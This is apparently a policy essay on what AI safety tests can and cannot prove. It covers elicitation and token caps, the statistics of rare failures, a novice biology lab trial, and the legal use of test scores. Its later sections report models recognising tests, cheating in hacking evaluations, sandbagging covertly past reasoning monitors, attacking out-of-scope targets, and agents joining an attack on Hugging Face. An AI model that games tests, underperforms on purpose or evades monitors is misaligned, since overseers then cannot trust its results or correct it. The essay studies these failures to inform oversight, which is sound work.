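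The British change narrowed the societal work without ending it. The institute's staff helped to run both sets of persuasion experiments, which are among the largest and most careful studies of how AI affects people, and published the results. The persuasion work probably survived because of its obvious connection to security, through fraud and foreign interference in elections. The government could also defend dropping the work on bias by pointing out that Britain already has an equality regulator. That defence would be stronger if the institute had given regulators its methods and staff time, as the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted it to do for sector regulators in 2024.

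The studies of hiring and employment came from universities instead and depended on private companies agreeing to share data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues needed ADP's payroll records, and Bommasani and colleagues needed an agreement with pymetrics that protected their independence. That agreement gave them access only until December 31, 2025, so they would need the vendor's permission again to test whether its newer models reject the same people everywhere.

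## What a test that finds nothing can show

Testers who examine a single model cannot see most effects on hiring or public opinion, because those effects depend on how millions of people use many models. Testing works better for hacking and other dangerous capabilities, since testers can watch a model attempt the task. Even so, a test that finds a danger is much stronger evidence than a test that finds none.

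If a model breaks into a computer system during an evaluation, the testers know that it can. If it fails, they know only that it failed with the instructions, supporting software, computing power and number of attempts they gave it. An attacker might change any of these and succeed. A success sets a lower bound on what the model can do, but a government deciding whether to allow a release needs an upper bound.

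Testers may also want to know how often a model misbehaves, for example by answering harmful requests. They can calculate an upper limit on that rate from a long run of good answers, but for rare failures the limit is often too high to be reassuring.

### What a clean result assumes

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions a developer needs in order to claim that a model is safe because it failed to complete test tasks. Barnett and Thiergart wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. It examines the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Under these policies, a developer works out how a model might cause harm, designs tasks that stand in for that harm, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer has to deal with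 the risk before going further; otherwise, the developer treats the model as safe.

That last step depends on three assumptions: the developer has thought of every serious way the model could cause harm, the model could not cause those harms without the tested skills, and the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. If any of these is false, a dangerous model can pass.

A model that fails a test may still have the skill being tested. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck on the simulation's ordinary IT systems. An attacker who already had a way past those systems might get much further with the same model.

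Barnett and Thiergart think a developer could in principle justify all three assumptions for misuse by people, because the testers only have to be better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. They currently see no way to justify the assumptions for a model that acts on its own, because it might cause harm in a way no human would think of, or deliberately underperform in the tests.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that current kinds of evaluation cannot set an upper bound on a model's abilities, however much effort goes into them, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do.

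When a model fails at every part of a task, even after many skilled people have tried to help it, that is good evidence that it lacks the ability. Nobody seriously worries that GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, could plan a cyberattack with a better prompt. Failure is much weaker evidence when a model can nearly do the task, which is when a developer most needs an answer.

### Getting more out of the same model

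The main example in the companion paper comes from 2024. CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark, includes buffer overflows, which are flaws that let an attacker write more data into part of a program's memory than it can hold. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of them. About two months later, a Google team working on Project Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and 100 per cent with several attempts.

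Anyone who relied on the first result would have concluded that GPT-4 Turbo was almost useless for this kind of attack. That model is obsolete and testers have learned from episodes like this, so a gap that large may be unusual now. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR found that, on some tasks for AI agents, changing the elicitation affected scores much more than changing the model version.

Computing power can make a similar difference. Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model can use on each task, partly because tokens cost money. In May 2026 AISI acknowledged that tests under its standard cap of 2.5 million tokens per hacking task understated what the best models could do. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, gives an idea of how much.

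The researchers raised the cap on tokens and recorded which tasks the models could then solve. About 8 per cent of AISI's short hacking tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and a few took up to 50 million. AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

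In AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time the task would take a person. A low token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including the complicated attacks that governments worry about most. No model completed AISI's 20-hour simulated attack on a company network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a fixed token cap hides more of each new generation's ability and makes progress look slower than it is. For models released in the previous year, AISI found that the trend in hacking ability was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

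Extra computing power does not help on every task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks outside hacking, with much larger token caps than usual and repeated submissions allowed. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. The gain varied widely between models, and the test used only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark that testers already run with large caps, nearly doubling the cap added 0.3 points. Scores on a set of medical questions hardly changed.

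When a score levels off like this, the testers have some evidence of a real limit, although McFadyen and colleagues point out that using the computing power differently might still raise the score. On AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, so AISI had established only lower bounds for them.

Models seem to benefit most from extra computing power when they can check their own work, as with code that either runs or crashes. In AISI's hacking tests, the models got automatic feedback on whether they had solved the task. A real hacker gets much the same feedback by seeing whether an attack works. Somebody following a chatbot's advice in a laboratory may wait days to find out that an experiment has failed, so extra computing power would probably help less there.

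### Warning signs before the danger

Companies try to avoid measuring the exact limit of a dangerous ability by testing for a weaker ability that should appear earlier. Their policies call for stronger protections when a test finds it. For example, a model will probably be able to write basic programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. If a test finds no such warning sign, the developer assumes it can safely train a somewhat larger model.

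Barnett and Thiergart accept the example about programming but doubt that developers can rely on the general pattern. Developers can rely on it only if the model cannot skip the weaker ability. The gap between the two abilities also has to be large enough, and the tests frequent enough, for somebody to notice the weaker one before the stronger one appears. Nobody has a method for predicting the size of that gap, and a single improvement in training might produce both abilities at once.

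New elicitation methods can also raise a model's score suddenly, without any further training. Better software around GPT-4 Turbo raised its score on buffer overflows from 5 to 71 per cent. A developer treating a score of 30 per cent as its warning sign would have had no warning before the score reached 71.

Developers could make up for an uncertain gap by forecasting well, but they would have to track everything that improves their models, including data quality and better algorithms as well as computing power. They would also need a record of accurate forecasts, which Barnett and Thiergart say does not exist. More recent evidence from AISI is mixed. An exponential curve has fitted past progress in hacking reasonably well, but in February 2026 AISI estimated that the models' time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, about half the doubling time it had estimated the previous November. A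 developer who had scheduled tests using the November figure would have tested about half as often as it needed to.

### Threats missing from the list

Testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained partly on genetic data might notice biological threats that people miss, so no expert would have written a test for them. Their example is hypothetical, but OpenAI has since had two milder, real cases. It released the sycophantic GPT-4o update without a test for sycophancy. Its 2026 hacking evaluation measured whether agents could exploit specified flaws, but not whether they would break into Hugging Face.

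Open-ended red-teaming helps here, because the testers can follow up anything odd they see. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that, in red-teaming, "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low". Red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources, and their findings vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds of attack they try.

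Bengio and colleagues also report that reliable testing before release became harder during 2025, partly because models had become better at telling tests from real use. The mainstream view is now quite close to the one Barnett and Thiergart held in 2024, at least about the danger of a clean result. Bengio and colleagues do not conclude that testing is a poor foundation for policy, and their report makes no policy recommendations.

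### Counting rare failures

Testers who see no failures can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of occasions and the testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

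After 1,000 trials with no failures, the upper bound on a model's failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. A model that failed more often than that would pass all 1,000 trials less than one time in 20. The true rate might be zero, but it could also be 0.3 per cent, which would mean 3 million failures in a billion uses. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so two questions from each would make a billion uses in a week.

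| Clean independent trials | Highest failure rate they leave open | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 174 | 5.7 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 | 3 million |
| 2,100 | 1 in 701 | 1.4 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

Ruling out a failure rate of one in ten million takes about 30 million trials without a failure. A developer could perhaps afford this for short questions that software can grade, but not for long tasks. Each attempt by a Claude model at AISI's simulated attack costs about $85, so 30 million attempts would cost more than $2.5 billion.

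Whether such a low rate matters depends on the harm. A developer can apologise for an insult that occurs once in ten million uses, but if its chatbot gives real help with a biological weapon at the same rate, a billion uses could produce 100 such cases.

### When trials are not independent

The figures in the table are also the best case, because they assume that each trial is drawn independently from the conditions in which the model will be used. Test designers often break this assumption by writing many versions of a few basic questions. A model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others, so each extra version adds little information.

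Survey statisticians correct for overlap between questions with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ measures how closely the answers within a group agree. If 1,000 questions come in groups of 25 and ρ is a modest 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 1,000 questions then give about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3 to about 1 per cent. The correction is only approximate.

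A failure rate calculated from test questions is even less reliable when people attack the model, because attackers don't send requests at random. They try variations until one works, then use it again and perhaps post it online, so a model that fails on 0.1 per cent of test questions may fail nearly every time for somebody who knows which request to send. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest.

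Agents that communicate do not act independently. OpenAI's agents were sharing methods on a message board when hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody could have estimated the chance of that by testing agents one at a time and multiplying the probabilities.

### Eight test suites

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to eight widely used test suites of 250 to 2,100 questions each. If a model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of requests, seven of the eight suites are large enough to have at least a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If the rate is 0.1 per cent, the model has a 59 per cent chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, a popular set of 520 questions. For a 95 per cent chance of catching that model, testers would need about 3,000 questions, more than any suite in the audit has.

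The audit suggests that these tests can be informative, depending on the harm rate in question. If a tester wants to know whether a model's harm rate is 1 per cent or half that, a clean run on AdvBench is strong evidence for the lower rate, under which it is about 14 times as likely. If the choice is between 0.1 per cent and half that, a clean run is only about 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, so the tester learns almost nothing. Below some rate, which Kaur shows how to calculate, no affordable set of fixed questions will help, and a developer has to rely on other kinds of evidence.

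The arithmetic is easy to check, but the harm rates are assumptions, because developers have published few estimates for their latest models. The eight suites also measure different things. One tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice exam. The audit is therefore more useful for showing what a suite of a given size can establish than for ranking the eight.

It also found that, in nine documents developers published about their models between 2023 and 2025, only one harm result came with exact numbers of both failures and trials. Even exact counts can mislead. Anthropic reported in 2023 that Claude 2 had given an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test questions. But the company had collected five answers to each question and did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were judged more harmful. Users receive individual answers,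 so the rate per answer matters to them, and it was not reported.

An October 2026 preprint, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, similarly criticises more recent claims. A developer that reports a failure rate of 0 per cent without saying how many trials it ran or how it rounded has not even shown that its testers saw no failures.

### Novices in a laboratory

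The errors discussed so far make models look safer than they are, but tests can also exaggerate a danger. Leading models do better than human experts on some benchmarks of biological knowledge, which is a large part of the case for worrying that they could help an amateur make a weapon. But these benchmarks cannot show whether an amateur with a chatbot could do the laboratory work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory near Boston. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the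 companies' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance, and there was no significant difference on any individual task either.

The transcripts suggest some reasons. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for a harder task. Novices lacked the knowledge to spot these errors, whereas the expert scientists who write the questions in biology benchmarks know what to ask and when to distrust an answer. Both groups in the study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows what to do with your hands.

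The same cautions apply to this trial, which is also a test that found nothing. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. So few people finished that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

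The top of that range is the study's most useful number for a policymaker, because it suggests that in mid-2025 AI probably did not triple a novice's chances on a typical task. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since a skilled user, a newer model or better software might produce a much larger effect. The trial ended in August 2025, so it covers no models released since. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading AI companies, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

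*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains how benchmarks can either overestimate or underestimate what a model can do. Benchmark questions are tidier than real tasks, which makes models look better than they are. Testers also tend to measure average performance on small budgets, when what matters for a dangerous ability is the best performance anyone could get from the model. A developer using the same set of tests can therefore overrate a model's help to beginners and underrate its help to experts.

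### How far the remedies go

Developers and regulators have several ways to make a clean result more trustworthy. None of them works against every weakness.

| Remedy | Limits it eases | Limits it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margins | Gains from known ways to improve a model | Sudden jumps, and threats nobody listed |
| Repeated testing | Occasional failures, and small gaps between warning sign and danger | Very rare failures, and abilities that appear together |
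| Better access than attackers have | Weak elicitation, for misuse of hosted models | Stolen or published weights, and models acting on their own |
| Counting an unjustified assumption as a failed test | Developers' incentive to run weak tests | The lack of good evidence itself |

Safety margins are the easiest to adopt, and recent research gives some idea of how large they should be. Raising the token cap increased AISI's estimate of the best models' time horizon about sevenfold, so a margin that allowed for a doubling would have been far too small. AISI now tests at several caps and is trying to find the point at which raising the cap further no longer helps a model solve harder tasks. That would turn some of its lower bounds into reasonable estimates of the limit of a model's ability, at least with the tools AISI uses. But a margin has to start from a measured ability, so it offers no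 protection against a threat that nobody measured.

Repeated runs help most with failures that are neither constant nor extremely rare. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), researchers gave AI agents 20 tasks and checked whether they did irreversible damage. The smallest model did damage on seven tasks, and each of the four most capable models did damage on one. But on the one task where the most capable model did damage, a single-run audit would have missed it 84 per cent of the time. If each run is independent, testers would need 18 runs of that task for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the damage. Many evaluators could do 18 runs, but few could do the millions needed to find the rarest failures.

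Better tests can partly make up for having fewer of them. Kaur recommends that testers first try their method on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Suppose the method succeeds with 90 per cent of capable models and gives a false alarm with 10 per cent of incapable ones. If it then finds nothing in a new model, that result is nine times as likely for an incapable model as for a capable one (0.9 divided by 0.1). With AdvBench-style questions and a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, a tester would need about 4,400 clean answers to learn as much. Developers often have suitable models for this check but almost never publish how well their methods did on them.

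Better access gives testers an advantage over attackers. They can use a version of the model without refusals, for example, or train it further on the dangerous task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. For a hosted model, it is therefore reasonable to believe that ordinary criminals will not find much that the testers missed. A government's hackers might, since they have expertise and money that few testers can match. The advantage disappears if somebody steals the weights, so a developer who relies on it also has to prove that its security is good. Barnett and Thiergart want outside auditors to have the same access as the developer's own staff, but no government in Britain or the United States can currently demand this.

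The last remedy is a legal rule proposed in *Declare and Justify*, under which developers would publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify each one to outside experts. If a developer supplies no justification, or the experts find it inadequate, regulators would treat that as seriously as a test that revealed a danger, and could stop development. The rule would shift the consequences of ignorance onto developers, who could no longer gain by testing badly, but it would not produce new knowledge about the model.

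The objection is that the rule, taken literally, would halt the development of every advanced model until the science improved. Barnett and Thiergart themselves believe that nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions, particularly those about models acting on their own. People who share their view of the danger may welcome a halt. Others will see it as a pause presented as a reporting requirement, and would want Congress or Parliament to vote on it openly.

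A milder version already has some precedent. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models before releasing them, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The laboratory trial suggests that the danger from novices was modest at the time, so the companies may have been overcautious, but filters on questions about dangerous biology cause most customers very little inconvenience.

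A legislator could turn this practice into a duty, so that a developer that cannot justify an assumption must add protections suited to the danger it cannot exclude. This seems to me the best use of the idea, because a mistake would lead to a more restricted product instead of a halted industry. Somebody independent would still have to judge the justifications, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decisions about acceptable risk before release. In Britain the obvious candidate is AISI, which has the expertise but cannot make a developer disclose its assumptions.

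## Models that recognise they are being tested

An upper bound on a model's failure rate is useful only if the model behaves in tests as it does with customers. Leading models can now often tell tests from customer use, and they sometimes break the rules of the tests.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Sandbagging is deliberately underperforming, for example by giving a wrong answer to a question about dangerous biology that the model could have answered correctly. Cheating means reaching a result in a way that the rules forbid or the task was not meant to allow. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses "cheating" without necessarily implying that the model intends to deceive.

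| | Usual effect on the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | Behaviour looks better than it is | A model refuses a harmful request because it suspects a test |
| Sandbagging | Ability looks lower than it is | A model writes faulty code on purpose |
| Cheating | Ability looks higher than it is, if nobody notices | A model finds the hidden answer instead of solving the problem |

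These problems can occur separately, since a model may recognise a test and still do its best, or cheat on a job it believes is real.

### Why more trials do not help

Random grading mistakes roughly cancel out, so a larger test gives a better estimate. But a model that behaves better when it recognises a test biases estimates downwards. Suppose a model breaks the rules in a share b of its real tasks, recognises a share r of its tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Testers will then measure a rate of b(1 − r). If b is 1 per cent and r is 90 per cent, they will measure 0.1 per cent. Running ten times as many trials would only bring their estimate closer to 0.1 per cent, when the true rate is 1 per cent.

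The bias can also change between models. If the next model breaks the rules just as often in use but recognises 95 per cent of its tests, the measured rate halves to 0.05 per cent. The developer could then honestly report an improvement, although customers would see no change in the model's behaviour.

### How often models recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records of conversations and coding sessions into tests (413) and real use (333). Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's family the newest model scored highest.

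These scores measure how well models recognise tests when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly. The real sessions came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's actual traffic.

Developers mostly report a different measure, the share of test runs in which a model mentions in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. Reasoning models write out this "chain of thought" before they answer. A September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the share rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports such remarks in 10 to 15 per cent of Anthropic's behavioural audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, up from 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives figures for two kinds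 of test. OpenAI replayed its own staff's coding tasks with a new model, and Apollo looked for deception and sabotage in six artificial settings.

| Model | Test | Runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed staff tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed staff tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's settings, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's settings, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
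| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's settings, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

Astra mentioned testing more often than the older models did, but the type of test affected the rate even more. Such remarks are rare in some research, such as *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which found that 11 of 15 models made them in fewer than 5 per cent of runs under every condition.

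A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of such awareness in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity in about 29 per cent of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, reports that signs of awareness, internal or written, appeared in 7.6 per cent of individual conversation turns. The model mentioned this awareness in writing in only 1.1 per cent of turns, so anyone relying on its written reasoning would have missed about six out of seven cases.

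*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar mismatch in six open-weight models. All six internally represented the difference between tests and real use, but the strength of that signal for a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention testing.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

A test can still be trustworthy when models recognise it, because awareness misleads testers only if the model notices the test unprompted, changes its behaviour as a result, and does so often enough to affect the conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Nayan and colleagues showing that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently.

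The best evidence that models act differently when they recognise a test comes from experiments that alter their internal activity. Researchers find the pattern that distinguishes tests from real use, then strengthen or weaken it while the model runs. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that this changed safety-related behaviour, including compliance with harmful requests. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes a similar result for Sonnet 4.5 in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When Anthropic weakened features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing less and misbehaved more.

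The effect was smaller in Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reported "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", such as cooperation with misuse, and little effect elsewhere. One innocent explanation is that the model may spot real criminals partly by suspecting that their requests are artificial, in which case it would be just as suspicious outside tests.

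Other researchers edited the models' written reasoning instead. The Apollo and OpenAI study found that adding or removing remarks about testing changed how often models took covert actions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found such edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. But Bharadwaj describes work in which the AI company Goodfire and AISI concluded that stated awareness of testing makes newer open-weight models look safer than they are.

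These results may conflict less than they seem to. If a model acts on recognition that it never writes down, editing what it does write will have little effect. The kind of test the model suspects also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance with harmful requests to cases where the model thought the request was testing its abilities rather than its safety, so averaging over both kinds of suspected test could hide two real effects.

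### How much awareness would explain

Testers can sometimes check whether a model's awareness of being tested explains a good result. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 staff tasks, its monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times, 53 per cent fewer than the 73 times it flagged GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned testing, the reduction was about 57 per cent. So stated awareness does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might.

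Apollo's results differ by much more. In one of its simulations, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Astra were as inclined to falsify labels as Sol, awareness would have had to suppress the behaviour in about 99.5 per cent of runs (1 − 0.0017/0.36), about twice the highest rate of stated awareness that Apollo saw. I think it is more likely that Astra is better behaved, but these numbers don't show how much better.

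Apollo, which had three days for its tests, was more cautious. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. It had reached much the same view of early versions of Opus 4.6. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* adds that METR, reviewing Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6, rated the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain".

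Test awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI gave Astra hard hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and the model attacked simulated targets outside the scope of the task. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges that nothing is real, the test overstates the danger. But models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before real incidents, so a model's belief that it is being tested does not protect outsiders.

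### Cheating in capability tests

In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating in its hacking evaluations had tried to cheat. Models had to find hidden strings in simulated systems within set rules, and nobody prompted them to cheat. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that the study covered five models with 475 runs each. The cheating rate was 14.1 per cent (67 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and 7.8 per cent (37 runs) for Mythos Preview, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026).

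AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating, so it treats its counts as lower bounds. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which AISI thinks reflects differences in how companies train them. Asking the models about their cheating was little help, because they described it as wrong less than half the time.

An attempt to cheat affects a score only if it succeeds and the testers miss it. AISI reads the transcripts by hand before publishing, and says that to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published results. CAISI, its American counterpart, searched its past evaluations and found that models had successfully cheated on coding and hacking tests, in some cases by looking up published solutions.

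The effect on a score is sometimes tiny. In a web-research test of Opus 4.6, Anthropic found three more unintended solutions after publishing its results. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent.

METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

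| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the estimate too low, because the model might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for getting round the test. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considered none of the three resulting estimates robust.

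METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement seems reasonable, but the independent test was no longer the main evidence for it. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, and METR warned the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

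### Deliberate underperformance

There is much less evidence of models sandbagging without being told to. OpenAI therefore tested whether Astra could underperform on purpose without getting caught. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, instructions to do badly lowered the accuracy of both Astra and Sol from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

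This shows an ability, not a tendency. It weakens any argument that a low score must be genuine because the testers saw no sign of sandbagging, but it does not show that Astra's other low scores are false.

### Four replies

Testers can make their tests more like real work. OpenAI's replays start from genuine staff tasks. When another model had to pick the genuine continuation from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a perfect imitation. But Astra still mentioned testing in 9.6 per cent of these runs, against 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Testers might therefore gain more by choosing tasks that somebody would actually set than by adding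 convincing details.

Reading a model's stated reasoning has been one of the most useful checks, because it can show why the model did something. A 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers called this check valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information.

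AISI also found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning has nothing to read in such cases. AISI's study of cheating had already found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and in its other tests Astra broke fewer rules than Sol. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better, and in one sabotage test they caught almost everything. Sandbagging is harder to catch this way, because a deliberate mistake can look the same as an honest one. OpenAI says that if future models decline as much, it will probably lose much of its confidence that its current monitoring can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

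Researchers can look for signs that a model recognises a test in its internal activity, without relying on what the model writes. Heidari and colleagues found a usable signal in all six of their models, but only at some layers. Strong interference with one model made it return empty answers. Outside testers usually cannot use this method on closed models because they cannot see the weights.

Monitoring after release provides evidence of how models behave in real work. OpenAI now monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools. Such monitoring works only for hosted models, and it relies partly on written reasoning, which has become less informative.

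METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and disclosed Sol's misbehaviour. It said it could become more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which testers do not get in an ordinary evaluation before release.

### A test score as a legal trigger

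The classified benchmarks that select models for review under President Trump's June 2026 order are the nearest American equivalent to a legal trigger based on test scores, though the review is voluntary. A statute might instead require approval for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would then be exempt if METR counted cheating as failure, but would need approval under either of the other counting rules. Legislators would have to choose the counting rule themselves or say who should. The cautious choice is to require approval if any reasonable way of counting puts the model above the threshold.

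Sandbagging could have the opposite effect. If the law set a threshold of 75 per cent on the test of dangerous knowledge, Astra would exceed it when trying and fall below it when underperforming. This could happen without the developer intending it or knowing about it.

If a model succeeds at a test by permitted means, that is a sound reason for a law to require stronger safeguards, whether or not the model recognised the test. Good behaviour is a poor reason to remove safeguards if the model probably recognised the test.

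The law should also let evaluators report that a test was inconclusive, as Apollo did with Astra, and it should specify what happens next. If an inconclusive test has no consequences, developers have little reason to pay for tests that their models are less likely to recognise. A duty to add safeguards whenever tests cannot exclude a danger would cover this case too, without blocking the release.

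Li and colleagues want developers to report awareness measurements alongside safety results, and a statute could easily require this. The statute should not cap how often a model says it is being tested, because a model that recognised tests and never said so would comply. Training compute, which California's SB 53 uses to decide which developers it covers, avoids this problem because a model cannot change it during a test. But compute is a crude guide to danger, so a legislature could use it to decide which models need testing, and use the test results to decide which safeguards they need.
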